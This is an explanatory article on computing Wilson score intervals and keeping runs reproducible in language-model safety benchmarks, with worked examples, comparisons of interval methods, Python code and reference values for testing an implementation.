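# Wilson score intervals and reproducible runs in language-model safety benchmarks

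## What a safety benchmark run records and why its rate is uncertain

A safety benchmark is a set of prompts or tasks for measuring how often a language model behaves unsafely. Evaluators run the model on the set, record what it does and publish a percentage, such as the share of harmful requests it complied with or the share of simulated office tasks in which it leaked a confidential file. Developers and regulators use these percentages when deciding whether a model is fit for release. Each percentage comes from a limited number of attempts, so another run would probably give a somewhat different one. The usual way to show how much it might vary is an interval around the rate. The Wilson score interval, which the statistician Edwin Wilson published in 1927, is a good choice for these rates. Readers who want to check the figure also need a record of the run detailed enough to repeat it.

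### From item to unsafe rate

The model under test is the *target model*. Each prompt or task in the benchmark is an *item*, and one attempt by the target model at one item is a *trial*. For example, an item might ask for an email that poses as a bank to extract a customer's password. The evaluator's program sends the item to the target model, along with any standing instructions and settings such as the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each next word is. The model generates its reply piece by piece, drawing each piece at random from probabilities it has just computed. The program stores the whole exchange as a *trace*. For a single question, the trace holds two messages. For a task in which the model can use an email account, it also holds every tool call, every tool result and the final state of the mailbox.

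A *scorer*, another piece of code, turns the trace into a verdict, safe or unsafe. Some scorers search the reply for refusal phrases or check the mailbox for a sent message. A *pure scorer* is one whose verdict depends only on the trace and the scorer's own fixed code and settings. Other scorers pass the trace to a second language model, the *judge model*, and use its answer as the verdict. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks between 2018 and 2024 and found that 17.1% of them used judge models for at least part of the scoring. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026) treats grading by a language model as common.

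The *unsafe rate* is the number of unsafe verdicts divided by the number of scored trials. Trials that time out or produce a reply the scorer cannot classify have no verdict and don't count toward the denominator, so the evaluator should report how many there were. *LLM4SCREENLIT* (2025), a set of recommendations for language models that screen research literature, likewise asks authors to count invalid outputs and to state the rule for handling them.

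Suppose that a benchmark has 200 harmful requests, the evaluator runs one trial of each, and the scorer returns 200 verdicts, six of them unsafe. The unsafe rate is 6/200, or 3%. If the true rate were exactly 3% and the trials were independent, the binomial distribution implies that 16% of studies would get exactly six unsafe verdicts and 94% would get between 2 and 10. Evaluators doing identical work could therefore easily publish rates anywhere from 1% to 5% without making a mistake.

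### Four sources of variation

The measured rate depends partly on the choice of items. An evaluator who wrote 200 harmful requests could have written 200 others, and Bean and colleagues regard the items of any benchmark as a sample from a much larger set of possible ones. Replies also vary by chance, so a model may refuse a request once and comply when it is sent again. In agent tasks the environment varies too, and *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* lists environmental randomness alongside sampling randomness. The scorer also makes errors, and a judge model may return different verdicts on the same trace. Finally, a 2026 engineering post from the job-search company Indeed, *bootstrap confidence intervals for llm evaluation*, reports that changes in hardware, request batching or the behaviour of the provider's interface can alter the output for an identical input, even at temperature zero.

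An ordinary binomial interval treats every verdict as an independent draw with the same chance θ of being unsafe. Harmful requests plainly differ in how risky they are, so this looks like the wrong model. With one trial per item it is nevertheless the right one, provided that the items are independent random draws from some population. Let pᵢ be the chance that the target model replies unsafely to item i. Somebody who picks an item at random and collects one reply will get an unsafe reply with probability θ, the average of pᵢ over the population. The variance of that single outcome splits in two:

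θ(1 − θ) = Var(pᵢ) + average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

The term Var(pᵢ) is the variation between items, and the other term is the random variation in replies to the same item. Anthropic's post *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) similarly splits an item's score into a long-run mean and a random part. The binomial formula uses only the sum of the two terms, so it covers both the choice of items and the randomness in the replies.

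Two extreme cases show what the sum leaves out. In one population of requests, 3% always draw an unsafe reply and the rest never do. In another, every request has a 3% chance of drawing one. A random sample of 200 requests gives the same distribution of counts in both cases, so nobody could tell the populations apart from one trial per item. If the evaluator reran the same 200 items, the count would be six again every time for the first population, but for the second it would vary from run to run with a standard deviation of about 2.4.

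The evaluator therefore has to say which rate the interval is for. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a 2026 report from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy (performance on exactly these items) from generalized accuracy (performance across the wider population of similar items). The simple standard error gives valid intervals for generalized accuracy but needlessly wide ones for benchmark accuracy. In the example, a binomial interval around 3% is for the rate across harmful requests of this kind in general.

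That reading depends heavily on the random draw. In the review by Bean and colleagues, only 7.0% of benchmarks used random sampling as the sole method of choosing items. The trials can also fail to be independent. Ten rewordings of one request form a *cluster*, a group of trials whose outcomes tend to agree, and provide less information than ten unrelated requests. The *effective sample size* is the number of independent trials that would give the same precision as the clustered ones.

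Scorer errors are harder to account for. Suppose the scorer wrongly flags 1% of safe replies and misses no unsafe ones. About two of the six unsafe verdicts would then be false alarms, and the true rate would be nearer 2%. The binomial interval is for the rate of unsafe *verdicts*. It allows for chance variation in the number of false alarms, but with 20,000 trials instead of 200 it would narrow around the wrong rate. Judge models do err in consistent directions. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) lists biases toward longer responses, confident responses and the judge's own output. Software and hardware raise a similar problem. The interval accounts for variation that affects each call separately, along with the randomness in the replies. But a new version of the provider's software may shift every trial of a later run at once, and the spread within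 the earlier run can't reveal that shift.

### Confidence intervals and coverage

A *confidence interval* is a range calculated so that it should contain the true rate in a stated share of repeated studies. The stated share, usually 95%, is the nominal level, and the share the method actually achieves is its *coverage*.

For six unsafe verdicts in 200, the 95% Wilson interval runs from about 1.4% to 6.4%. It consists of the possible true rates that a score test, a standard check of whether a count is too surprising under a given rate, does not reject. A different count would give a different interval. If the true rate is 3%, only the intervals from counts of 2 to 10 contain it, so the coverage is the 94% calculated earlier, slightly below the nominal 95%.

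Researchers often measure coverage by simulation because they then know the true rate. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) drew 100 true rates at random, generated 200 datasets for each rate at each of several sample sizes, and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true rate. At 100 items, the textbook 95% interval (the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors) contained it 92.5% of the time.

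The 95% describes how often the method produces an interval that contains the true rate over many studies. It is not the probability that the true rate lies between 1.4% and 6.4%, although Bowyer and colleagues note that this reading is common. Once the run is over, the true rate and both ends of the interval are fixed, so the rate either lies between them or does not. Suppose that a far larger study of the same model and the same kind of request had already put the rate at 1.2%. Anyone who knew this would conclude that the interval from the run of 200 had missed the true rate, and would not give a 95% chance to the range from 1.4% to 6.4%. To attach a probability to one particular range, an analyst must first say which rates were plausible before the run. The result is then a Bayesian credible interval, which has a different meaning from a confidence interval even where their ends nearly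 coincide.

### Four ways to check a result

People use "reproduce" for at least four activities, and they need different materials.

To recompute the statistics, a second person needs the name of the interval method and the table of verdicts, which has one row per trial with the item's identifier. They should get 3% again, with the same interval to the last digit. Any difference points to an error in the arithmetic or the table.

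Rescoring the old traces requires the traces and the scorer's exact code and settings. A pure scorer must flag the same six unsafe replies. A judge model may flag five or seven, and since nothing else has changed, that difference comes from the judge model.

To run the target model again, the second person needs access to the same version of the model and a *run manifest*, which records the model, settings, data, code version and *seeds*. Seeds are the numbers that start pseudorandom generators and so fix their sequences of draws. Even with both, the new count may differ from six because of chance in the replies that the seeds do not control, or because of the machines used.

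To repeat the study with new items, another evaluator needs a description of the population of requests and how the original evaluator chose from it, precise enough to choose another 200. Only repeating the study with new items tests whether the rate holds for harmful requests of this kind in general. This is also what "repeated" means in the definition of a confidence interval for that general rate.

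Published results seldom include the information needed to rerun a benchmark. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) examined 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric from public sources in *Evaluation Cards* and found at least one basic setting missing from 96.5% of them. Temperature was missing from 93.9%. Their checklist was lenient, with no entry for seeds or hardware. Where a developer and an outside party had both reported on the same model and benchmark, the outside reports gave 16.6% of the basic settings on average and the developers' reports gave none. In 94 of 181 cases where several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than 5%. Differences in set-up may explain many of these gaps, but the 5% threshold makes no allowance for sampling variation, so chance will have produced some of them.

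### How often published evaluations omit uncertainty

In the largest count, by Bean and colleagues, 29 reviewers examined 445 papers from six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing. They found that 16.0% of the papers, or about 71, used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The figure is approximate because reviewers agreed only moderately. When second reviewers checked 46 of the papers, agreement across the questions was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Later writers, including Arawjo, quote the 16% without doing a new count, so their citations add no evidence.

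*BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024), an earlier and much smaller assessment, had less bleak results. It scored 24 benchmarks, most of them in common use, and found that 14 had neither evaluated the same model more than once nor reported significance or uncertainty. The gap between the two figures may come partly from the criterion, since a benchmark that repeated its runs was not counted among the 14 even if it reported no uncertainty. *BetterBench* also found that 17 of the 24 had no easy-to-run script for replicating the original results, and another four had a script for only some of the results.

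Neither count isolates safety benchmarks. The nearest category in the larger review, alignment, made up 8.1% of its papers. Because the counts cover conference papers, they leave out evaluations that developers publish themselves, where practice could be better or worse. Neither count extends past 2024, but the omission still occurs. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026), a paper on benchmarks for AI agents, states in its checklist that its main table gives point estimates without error bars and that its supplementary experiments are single runs.

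Evaluation software may be part of the cause. Arawjo reports that Weights & Biases Weave and promptfoo, two industry tools for testing language models, offer no estimate of uncertainty. LLM Comparator displays 95% intervals with no description of how they are computed, and Arawjo's earlier program, ChainForge, draws its bar charts without error bars.

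## Calculating the Wilson interval from counts

The Wilson interval uses two numbers from a run: the count of unsafe verdicts, x, and the number of scored trials, n. *Probable Inference, the Law of Succession, and Statistical Inference* (Wilson, 1927) describes the method. Calculating the interval requires solving a quadratic equation, which can be done with a pocket calculator.

### The binomial model

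The calculation treats x as a binomial count. If the true rate is p, the chance of exactly x unsafe verdicts in n trials is

C(n, x) pˣ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˣ

where C(n, x) is the number of ways to choose which x trials are the unsafe ones. The model assumes that every trial ends in one of two verdicts, that each verdict has the same chance p of being unsafe, and that no verdict affects another. One trial each on a random sample of requests meets the equal-chance condition even when the requests differ in risk, for the reason given in the previous section. The model also takes n as fixed in advance. An evaluator who keeps sending requests until the first unsafe reply breaks this condition, because n then depends on the verdicts.

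Under the model, the observed rate p̂ = x/n varies from study to study around p with a standard deviation of

√(p(1 − p)/n)

which statisticians call the *standard error*. It depends on the true rate. With 200 trials it is 0.70 percentage points if the true rate is 1%, 1.21 points at 3% and 1.68 points at 6%.

### From the test to the formula

For a reasonably large n, the difference between p̂ and p, measured in standard errors, roughly follows the standard normal distribution, which has 95% of its probability between −1.96 and 1.96. A score test at the 5% level therefore rejects a candidate rate p if the observed rate p̂ is more than z = 1.96 standard errors from p. For 99% confidence, z is 2.576.

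With six unsafe verdicts in 200 trials, four candidates come out as follows.

| Candidate rate | Standard error at that rate | Distance from the observed 3% | Verdict on the candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.70 points | 2.84 standard errors | reject |
| 2% | 0.99 points | 1.01 standard errors | keep |
| 6% | 1.68 points | 1.79 standard errors | keep |
| 7% | 1.80 points | 2.22 standard errors | reject |

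The interval is the set of all candidate values that the test doesn't reject. Any test yields a confidence interval in this way. The textbook chapter *Confidence Intervals* states that a 95% interval contains a value if and only if the test can't reject that value at the 5% level.

Nobody has to try the candidates one at a time, because the surviving ones satisfy

(p̂ − p)² ≤ z² p(1 − p)/n

*A note on Wilson coverage intervals for proportions estimated from complex samples*, published by Statistics Canada, solves the same inequality for survey data, with an adjusted sample size in place of n. Multiplying out, replacing p̂ with x/n and collecting the powers of p gives

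(n + z²) p² − (2x + z²) p + x²/n ≤ 0

The left side is a parabola that opens upward, so it is negative or zero exactly between its two roots. The usual formula for a quadratic gives those roots, which are the ends of the interval:

centre = (x + z²/2) / (n + z²)

half-width = z / (n + z²) × √(x(n − x)/n + z²/4)

The lower end is the centre minus the half-width, and the upper end is the centre plus the half-width.

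The centre of the interval is the rate the evaluator would get after adding z²/2 unsafe verdicts and z²/2 safe ones to the data, or about 1.92 of each at 95% confidence. This moves the centre from the observed rate p̂ towards one half by a fraction z²/(n + z²) of the distance, which is 1.9% for 200 trials and 28% for ten. The shift occurs because the standard error grows as the candidate rate approaches one half, so a candidate on that side of p̂ can lie further away without being rejected. The centre is only a step in the calculation, and the rate to publish is still x/n.

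### Six unsafe verdicts in 200

At 95% confidence, z = 1.95996 and z² = 3.8415. With x = 6 and n = 200:

1. n + z² = 203.8415
2. x + z²/2 = 6 + 1.9207 = 7.9207
3. centre = 7.9207 / 203.8415 = 0.03886
4. x(n − x)/n = 6 × 194 / 200 = 5.82
5. √(5.82 + 0.9604) = 2.6039
6. half-width = 1.95996 × 2.6039 / 203.8415 = 0.02504
7. lower end = 0.03886 − 0.02504 = 0.01382
8. upper end = 0.03886 + 0.02504 = 0.06389, when the rounding comes last

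The evaluator reports an observed rate of 3%, with a 95% interval from 1.4% to 6.4%. The interval extends 1.6 percentage points below the observed rate and 3.4 percentage points above it.

The interval is correct if the observed rate of 3% lies 1.96 standard errors from each end, with the standard error calculated at that end. At a true rate of 1.382%, the standard error is 0.826 percentage points, and the observed rate is 1.96 standard errors higher. At 6.389%, the standard error is 1.729 points, and the observed rate is 1.96 standard errors lower.

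### How the textbook interval differs

Statisticians call the textbook interval the *Wald interval*:

p̂ ± z √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

Brainder's *Confidence intervals for Bernoulli trials*, a statistics blog post, describes the Wald interval as the most common method and probably the most problematic one for small samples. For a count of six in 200, the 95% Wald interval runs from 0.6% to 5.4%.

Both methods keep the candidate values of p that lie within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate, p̂. Wilson's method recalculates the standard error for each candidate, while the Wald method calculates it once, from p̂. In the example, the Wald method uses 1.21 points for every candidate, which is too large for candidates below 3% and too small for those above. Because the Wald standard error does not change with p, there is no quadratic to solve and the interval is always symmetric around the observed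 rate.

Both ends of the Wald interval are too low here, as the binomial distribution shows, so the model looks safer than the data justify. The interval includes a true rate of 0.64%, at which only about one study in 500 would produce six or more unsafe verdicts. It also excludes a true rate of 6%, even though about 4% of studies would produce six or fewer at that rate. The upper end matters most for a release decision, and the Wald figure is a full percentage point below Wilson's.

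The gap between the Wald and Wilson intervals closes with more data. For 600 unsafe verdicts in 20,000 trials, both methods give 2.8% to 3.2%. But sample size alone is a poor guide to when the Wald interval is safe to use. Brown, Cai and DasGupta found its coverage erratic in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* and recommended Wilson's interval as one of the replacements.

### Ten attempts at a simulated network

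Some safety evaluations have far fewer than 200 trials because each one is expensive. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has built a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones", in which a model must carry out a 32-step attack that AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, but gives no interval. Each attempt had a budget of 100 million tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

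Here x counts completed attacks instead of unsafe verdicts, with x = 3 and n = 10. The centre is 4.9207 / 13.8415, or 35.6%. The half-width is 1.95996 × √(2.1 + 0.9604) / 13.8415, or 24.8%. The interval runs from 10.8% to 60.3%, so ten attempts are too few to distinguish a model that succeeds about one time in nine from one that succeeds more than half the time.

A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported six completions in ten attempts for a newer checkpoint of the same model. The centre is 57.2% and the half-width is 26.0 percentage points, so the interval runs from 31.3% to 83.2%. This time the observed rate, 60%, is above one half, so the centre is below the observed rate.

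The two intervals overlap between 31% and 60%. Doubling the number of completions is therefore weaker evidence of progress than it seems, although a proper comparison needs an interval for the difference between the two rates. AISI had other grounds for calling the newer checkpoint stronger, because it also completed a different range, "Cooling Tower", in three of ten attempts, and no model had completed that range before. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones" in three of ten attempts, so it has the same interval as the older checkpoint, 10.8% to 60.3%.

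All ten attempts used the same item, so these intervals estimate a narrower rate than the one in the 200-request example. If the attempts are independent, they estimate how often this checkpoint would complete this network with this budget and set-up. AISI warns that its ranges lack active defenders and are easier than many real targets, and it expects performance to rise with a larger token budget.

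The shaded bands in AISI's charts of the average number of steps completed show the lowest and highest results among the runs. Adding runs can only widen such a band or leave it unchanged, whereas it usually narrows a confidence interval.

### Software

SciPy, a scientific library for the Python programming language, calculates the interval in a few lines:

```python
from scipy.stats import binomtest

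result = binomtest(k=6, n=200)
ci = result.proportion_ci(confidence_level=0.95, method="wilson")
print(ci.low, ci.high)   # about 0.01382 and 0.06389
```

The `method` argument is essential because the default is not Wilson's method. SciPy's documentation page *BinomTestResult.proportion_ci* lists the default as `"exact"`, the Clopper–Pearson interval, which is calculated directly from binomial probabilities and tends to be wider. For six in 200, the default gives about 1.1% to 6.4%. The upper end matches Wilson's to one decimal place, so a reader could easily miss the substitution. The page's example, seven in 50, uses the default and prints 5.8% to 26.7%, while Wilson's method gives 7.0% to 26.2%. A third option, `"wilsoncc"`, adds a continuity correction to Wilson's method to account for counts being whole numbers. For six in 200, it gives a wider interval than Wilson's, 1.2% to 6.7%.

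The formula is also short enough to write out without SciPy:

```python
from math import sqrt
from statistics import NormalDist

def wilson(x, n, level=0.95):
    z = NormalDist().inv_cdf(0.5 + level / 2)
    centre = (x + z**2 / 2) / (n + z**2)
    half = z / (n + z**2) * sqrt(x * (n - x) / n + z**2 / 4)
    return centre - half, centre + half
```

Inspect, AISI's framework for running evaluations, has a built-in metric for the purpose, `ci_wilson()`. An evaluator adds it to the list of metrics for a task:

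```python
metrics=[mean(), ci_wilson()]
```

`ci_wilson()` works on scores of 0 and 1. Its `level` argument sets the confidence level, and its `cluster` argument adjusts the interval for related trials. AISI's documentation page *Scoring Metrics* recommends `ci_wilson()` over the general-purpose `ci()` for binary scores. By default, `ci()` uses a Student-t interval, which is similar to the Wald interval but somewhat wider in small samples. For three successes in ten trials, the t formula gives an interval of −4.6% to 64.6%, which includes impossible negative success rates.

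The scoring direction and the handling of repeated attempts can both change what the `ci_wilson()` result means. If the scorer gives 1 for a *safe* reply, the interval is for the safe rate. For 194 safe replies in 200, it runs from 93.6% to 98.6%, and subtracting both ends from 100% gives the interval for the unsafe rate, 1.4% to 6.4%. Inspect normally averages the scores from repeated attempts at an item before passing them to a metric, so ten attempts at one network could reach the metric as a single score of 0.3. The evaluator should confirm that the interval uses the intended n.

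### Errors in two recent papers

Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), who study how much the measured success rates of attacks on language models vary, report Wilson intervals throughout. The formula in their appendix is wrong. In terms of p̂, the correct formula is

[p̂ + z²/2n ± z √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

The appendix puts z/(1 + z²/n) in front of the square root, where only z belongs, and then divides the whole expression by 1 + z²/n, so the half-width is divided twice. This error could come from mixing two correct layouts, one that divides everything at the end and one that divides the centre and the half-width separately.

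At the appendix's sample size of 5,000 prompt-seed pairs, the slip narrows the interval by less than 0.1%, too little to notice in a chart. It matters for anyone who copies the formula into a smaller study. With six unsafe verdicts in 200 trials, the formula gives 1.4% to 6.3%, which is still nearly right. With three in ten, it gives 17.7% to 53.4% instead of 10.8% to 60.3%, which is 28% too narrow. The paper's own error bars may be correct if the code that produced them used a standard library.

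The same appendix describes the interval as p̂ − ε to p̂ + ε, symmetric around the observed rate. That description fits the Wald interval. A Wilson interval is symmetric around the observed rate only when that rate is one half.

Kordonsky, Levi and colleagues (2026), in work on security flaws in generated code, wrongly describe their Wilson intervals as "closed-form binomial, with no Normality assumption". Wilson's method takes the standard error from the binomial model and, unlike the Wald interval, does not use an estimated one. But it still relies on the normal approximation, which is where the cut-off of 1.96 comes from.

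With only ten trials, the error in the Wilson interval's approximation is noticeable. For three successes in ten, the interval's lower end is 10.8%. If the interval used binomial probabilities directly, as Clopper–Pearson does, a model with that true success rate would succeed three or more times in 2.5% of ten-trial studies. The actual binomial probability is 8.4%. The wording doesn't seem to affect the paper's numbers. For example, the paper reports 69.4% for its main method on one set of tests, with an interval from 59.7% to 77.6%, and the Wilson formula gives exactly those figures for 68 successes in 98 trials.

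### Values for testing an implementation

A correct implementation should reproduce these 95% intervals. Rounding z to 1.96 can change the last digit by one.

| Count | Lower end | Upper end |
|---|---|---|
| 6 in 200 | 0.01382 | 0.06389 |
| 194 in 200 | 0.93611 | 0.98618 |
| 7 in 50 | 0.06951 | 0.26186 |
| 3 in 10 | 0.10779 | 0.60322 |
| 5 in 10 | 0.23659 | 0.76341 |
| 6 in 10 | 0.31267 | 0.83182 |

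Small samples are the better test, because most mistakes almost vanish in large ones. If the result for three in ten is wrong, its value often identifies the cause:

| Result for 3 in 10 | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| 0.01597 to 0.58403 | Wald interval |
| −0.04555 to 0.64555 | Student-t interval |
| 0.06674 to 0.65245 | Clopper–Pearson interval, SciPy's default |
| 0.08095 to 0.64633 | Wilson interval with continuity correction |
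| 0.17654 to 0.53447 | half-width divided twice by 1 + z²/n |

There are two further checks. For any count, swapping the safe and unsafe verdicts should turn an interval from a to b into one from 1 − b to 1 − a. A count of zero should give a lower end of zero, apart from floating-point rounding error.

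## Choosing an interval when unsafe outputs are rare

The Wald and Wilson intervals are nearly the same in large samples with many unsafe verdicts, but safety evaluators often see far fewer. A model trained to refuse harmful requests may give one unsafe reply in 200 trials, or none, and the interval then depends heavily on the method.

### How five intervals are built

The Wald and Wilson intervals both use the normal approximation and differ only in the standard error.

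The 95% *Clopper–Pearson interval* uses binomial probabilities directly. Its upper limit is the unsafe-output rate at which the observed count or a lower one has a 2.5% probability, and its lower limit is the rate at which the observed count or a higher one has that probability. Statisticians call the interval exact because its coverage never falls below 95%, whatever the true rate. Coverage is usually above 95% because counts are whole numbers, so the method can't achieve exactly 95% coverage at every rate.

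The *Agresti–Coull interval* uses the Wald formula, but takes the centre of Wilson's interval as the estimated proportion and n + z² as the number of trials. At 95% confidence this is nearly the same as adding two unsafe and two safe verdicts to the data. Agresti and Coull (1998), in *Approximate is Better than "Exact" for Interval Estimation of Binomial Proportions*, proposed it for introductory courses, where Wilson's formula is awkward to teach. The Agresti–Coull interval always contains the Wilson interval. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2002), in *Confidence Intervals for a binomial proportion and asymptotic expansions*, compared several alternatives to the Wald interval and found that this one has the greatest expected length.

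The *Beta-Bernoulli credible interval* is Bayesian and starts from a prior distribution, which describes how plausible the analyst considers each rate before the run. If the analyst considers every rate from 0 to 1 equally plausible, x unsafe verdicts in n trials turn the prior into a Beta(x + 1, n − x + 1) distribution, and the interval runs from that distribution's 2.5th to its 97.5th percentile. The *Jeffreys interval* works the same way but uses a prior that favours rates near 0 and 1, which gives a Beta(x + ½, n − x + ½) distribution.

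For 200 trials, the five methods give these 95% intervals:

| Method | 0 unsafe | 1 unsafe | 6 unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 0% to 0% | −0.48% to 1.48% | 0.64% to 5.36% |
| Wilson | 0% to 1.88% | 0.09% to 2.78% | 1.38% to 6.39% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0% to 1.83% | 0.01% to 2.75% | 1.11% to 6.41% |
| Agresti–Coull | −0.38% to 2.27% | −0.20% to 3.06% | 1.23% to 6.54% |
| Beta-Bernoulli, uniform prior | 0.01% to 1.82% | 0.12% to 2.74% | 1.41% to 6.38% |

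Analysts normally replace negative lower ends with zero. The Clopper–Pearson and uniform-prior intervals have almost the same upper ends because both are percentiles of nearly identical Beta distributions, with Clopper–Pearson using Beta(x + 1, n − x). The Wald interval has by far the lowest upper ends, and it has no width when the count is zero.

### Coverage averaged over all true rates

Agresti and Coull calculated the average coverage of nominal 95% intervals when every true rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The Wald interval averaged 64.1% with five trials and 92.2% with 100. Clopper–Pearson fell from 99.0% to 96.5%, while Wilson's interval stayed between 95.1% and 95.5% at every sample size they listed.

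Bowyer and colleagues found similar results in a simulation of 80,000 datasets of 3, 10, 30 or 100 independent items, with true rates drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. They compared the Wald interval with a Wilson interval, a Clopper–Pearson interval, a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior, and a bootstrap interval, which resamples the observed verdicts thousands of times. The Wald interval's coverage at 100 items was 92.5%, close to Agresti and Coull's 92.2%. The bootstrap also fell short of its nominal level. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to nominal coverage even in the small samples. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either of these and regard Clopper–Pearson as too wide.

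The Bayesian interval had an advantage in this experiment because the simulation drew its true rates from the same uniform distribution that the interval uses as its prior, which guarantees an average coverage of 95%. Wilson's interval had no such advantage, so its result is more informative. Bowyer and colleagues try other distributions in an appendix.

A method could fail badly at a true rate of 0.1% without much effect on either average. Under a uniform distribution, only about one true rate in 100 is below 1%, and half are above 50%. Agresti and Coull also tried a distribution concentrated around 10%, but it too puts hardly any weight below 1%.

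The short Python example in Bowyer and colleagues' paper causes an error because it passes the method and the confidence level to SciPy's `proportion_ci` in the wrong order. Naming the arguments fixes this.

### Coverage when the true rate is near zero

At four low true rates, the binomial distribution gives these coverages for 200 trials:

| True rate | Expected unsafe verdicts | Wald | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson | Agresti–Coull | Uniform prior |
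|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08% | 0.16 | 14.8% | 85.2% | 98.9% | 99.9% | 85.2% |
| 0.1% | 0.2 | 18.1% | 98.3% | 98.3% | 99.9% | 81.9% |
| 0.5% | 1 | 63.2% | 92.0% | 98.1% | 98.1% | 92.0% |
| 1% | 2 | 86.5% | 94.8% | 98.4% | 98.4% | 94.8% |

The Wald interval fails when unsafe outputs are rare because most studies of a very safe model see no unsafe verdicts, and the interval then contains only zero. Adding trials can also lower its coverage. Brown and colleagues calculated that at a true rate of 0.5%, coverage is 94.5% with 591 trials and 79.2% with 592. When a study sees exactly one unsafe verdict, the upper end of the interval is about 2.96/n, which is just above 0.5% for 591 trials and just below it for 592. About 15% of studies of this size get that result, and the extra trial makes all of their intervals miss the true rate.

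Wilson's interval has a smaller defect of the same kind. For a count of one, its lower end is about 0.1765/n, or 0.088% with 200 trials. If the true rate is just below this value, the expected number of unsafe verdicts is just under 0.177. About 84% of studies will have none, and their intervals will start at zero and contain the true rate. The other 16% will have at least one, and their intervals will lie entirely above the true rate, so the coverage is about 84%. With more trials, this drop in coverage occurs at a rate closer to zero, but Brown and colleagues show that it never disappears.

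All of these misses overstate the risk. An interval understates the risk only if it ends below the true rate, and the lowest upper end Wilson's method can give for 200 trials is 1.88%. The overstatement can also be slight. An evaluator might report a lower end of 0.088% for a model whose true rate is 0.08%, which would seldom affect a release decision.

Agresti and Coull point out that with 100 trials, coverage is below 90% for only 0.2% of all possible rates, but a good model's unsafe rate may well lie in that 0.2%. Agresti and Coull suggest replacing the lower end for a count of one with 0.051/n, which for 200 trials lowers it from 0.088% to 0.026%. The minimum coverage then rises to about 89.5% in large samples. Brown and colleagues also adjust the lower ends for counts of two and three. The ordinary Wilson formula includes neither change. They find that, without any adjustment, the minimum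 coverage in large samples is about 92% when the expected number of unsafe outputs is at least one, and 93.8% when it is at least ten.

The uniform-prior interval does worse than Wilson's in this range. Its coverage falls to about 79% when the true rate is just below 0.12%. When the true rate is below 0.0126%, coverage is zero because even the interval for a count of zero starts above the true rate. These misses also overstate the risk. When the count is zero, an analyst can avoid the problem by reporting only an upper credible bound.

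### No unsafe verdicts in 200 trials

An observed rate of 0% is compatible with a range of true rates. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no unsafe verdict in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The exact upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance small enough to rule out. For a one-sided bound at 95% confidence, the chance is 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3.00. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n, which is called the *rule of three*. For 200 trials it gives 1.5%, and the exact value is 1.49%.

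A two-sided 95% interval allows only a 2.5% chance that its upper limit falls below the true rate. Agresti and Coull note that the rule then becomes 3.69/n, which gives 1.84% for 200 trials. The exact (Clopper–Pearson) limit is 1.83%. Wilson's two-sided upper limit for a zero count is z²/(n + z²), or 1.88%. These limits are so close that the choice between Wilson and Clopper–Pearson hardly matters for a two-sided interval when the count is zero.

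The evaluator should choose between a one-sided and a two-sided interval before the run. Suppose someone plans to report two-sided 95% Clopper–Pearson intervals but switches to the one-sided bound whenever the count is zero, because an upper limit of 1.49% looks better than 1.83%. At a true rate of 1.5%, 4.9% of studies would have no unsafe verdicts, and their upper bound would be below the true rate. Another 1.1% would have eight or more, and their interval would be entirely above it. Coverage would therefore be 94.0%, below the 95% that the two-sided method guarantees.

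### Claims of the form "at most x"

A release criterion may require an unsafe rate of at most 1%. Only the interval's upper limit matters for this criterion, so the evaluator can put the whole 5% error allowance there, which changes z in Wilson's formula from 1.96 to 1.645. For zero unsafe verdicts in 200 trials, the one-sided Wilson upper bound is 2.7055/202.7055, or 1.33%, compared with the exact bound of 1.49%.

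Wilson's one-sided 95% bound, 1.33%, is too low in this case. If the true rate were just above it, 6.8% of studies would see no unsafe verdict and report a bound below the true rate, instead of the intended 5%. Yet Wilson's two-sided upper end, 1.88%, is higher than the exact one. In a large sample, a model whose true rate equals Wilson's bound for a zero count has a probability of about e^(−z²) of producing that count. When z is 1.96, this is 2.1%, below the intended 2.5%, so the normal approximation makes the bound higher than it needs to be. When z is 1.645, it is 6.7%, above the intended 5%, so the bound is too low.

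Wilson's upper bound is too low at some small rates, but not all. Liu and Kott (2009), in *Evaluating Alternative One-Sided Coverage Intervals for a Proportion*, compared one-sided 95% bounds for samples of 30. By the symmetry they describe, their results for lower bounds near a rate of 1 also apply to upper bounds near 0. There, Wilson's bound covers the true rate more than 95% of the time on average, though less often than Clopper–Pearson. Garthwaite and colleagues (2021), in *Locally correct confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*, likewise describe the coverage of Wilson's 97.5% upper bounds as usually close to nominal and sometimes below it.

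With 200 trials, the Wilson upper bound is never lower than 1.33%, so its coverage is 100% for all true rates up to that value. Just above it, coverage drops to 93.2%. Coverage then rises to 98.9% as the true rate approaches 2.2%, and drops again to 93.7% there. Average coverage is above 95%, but a developer who reports zero unsafe outputs and claims a rate of "at most 1.33%" is relying on the method at one of the points where its coverage is low.

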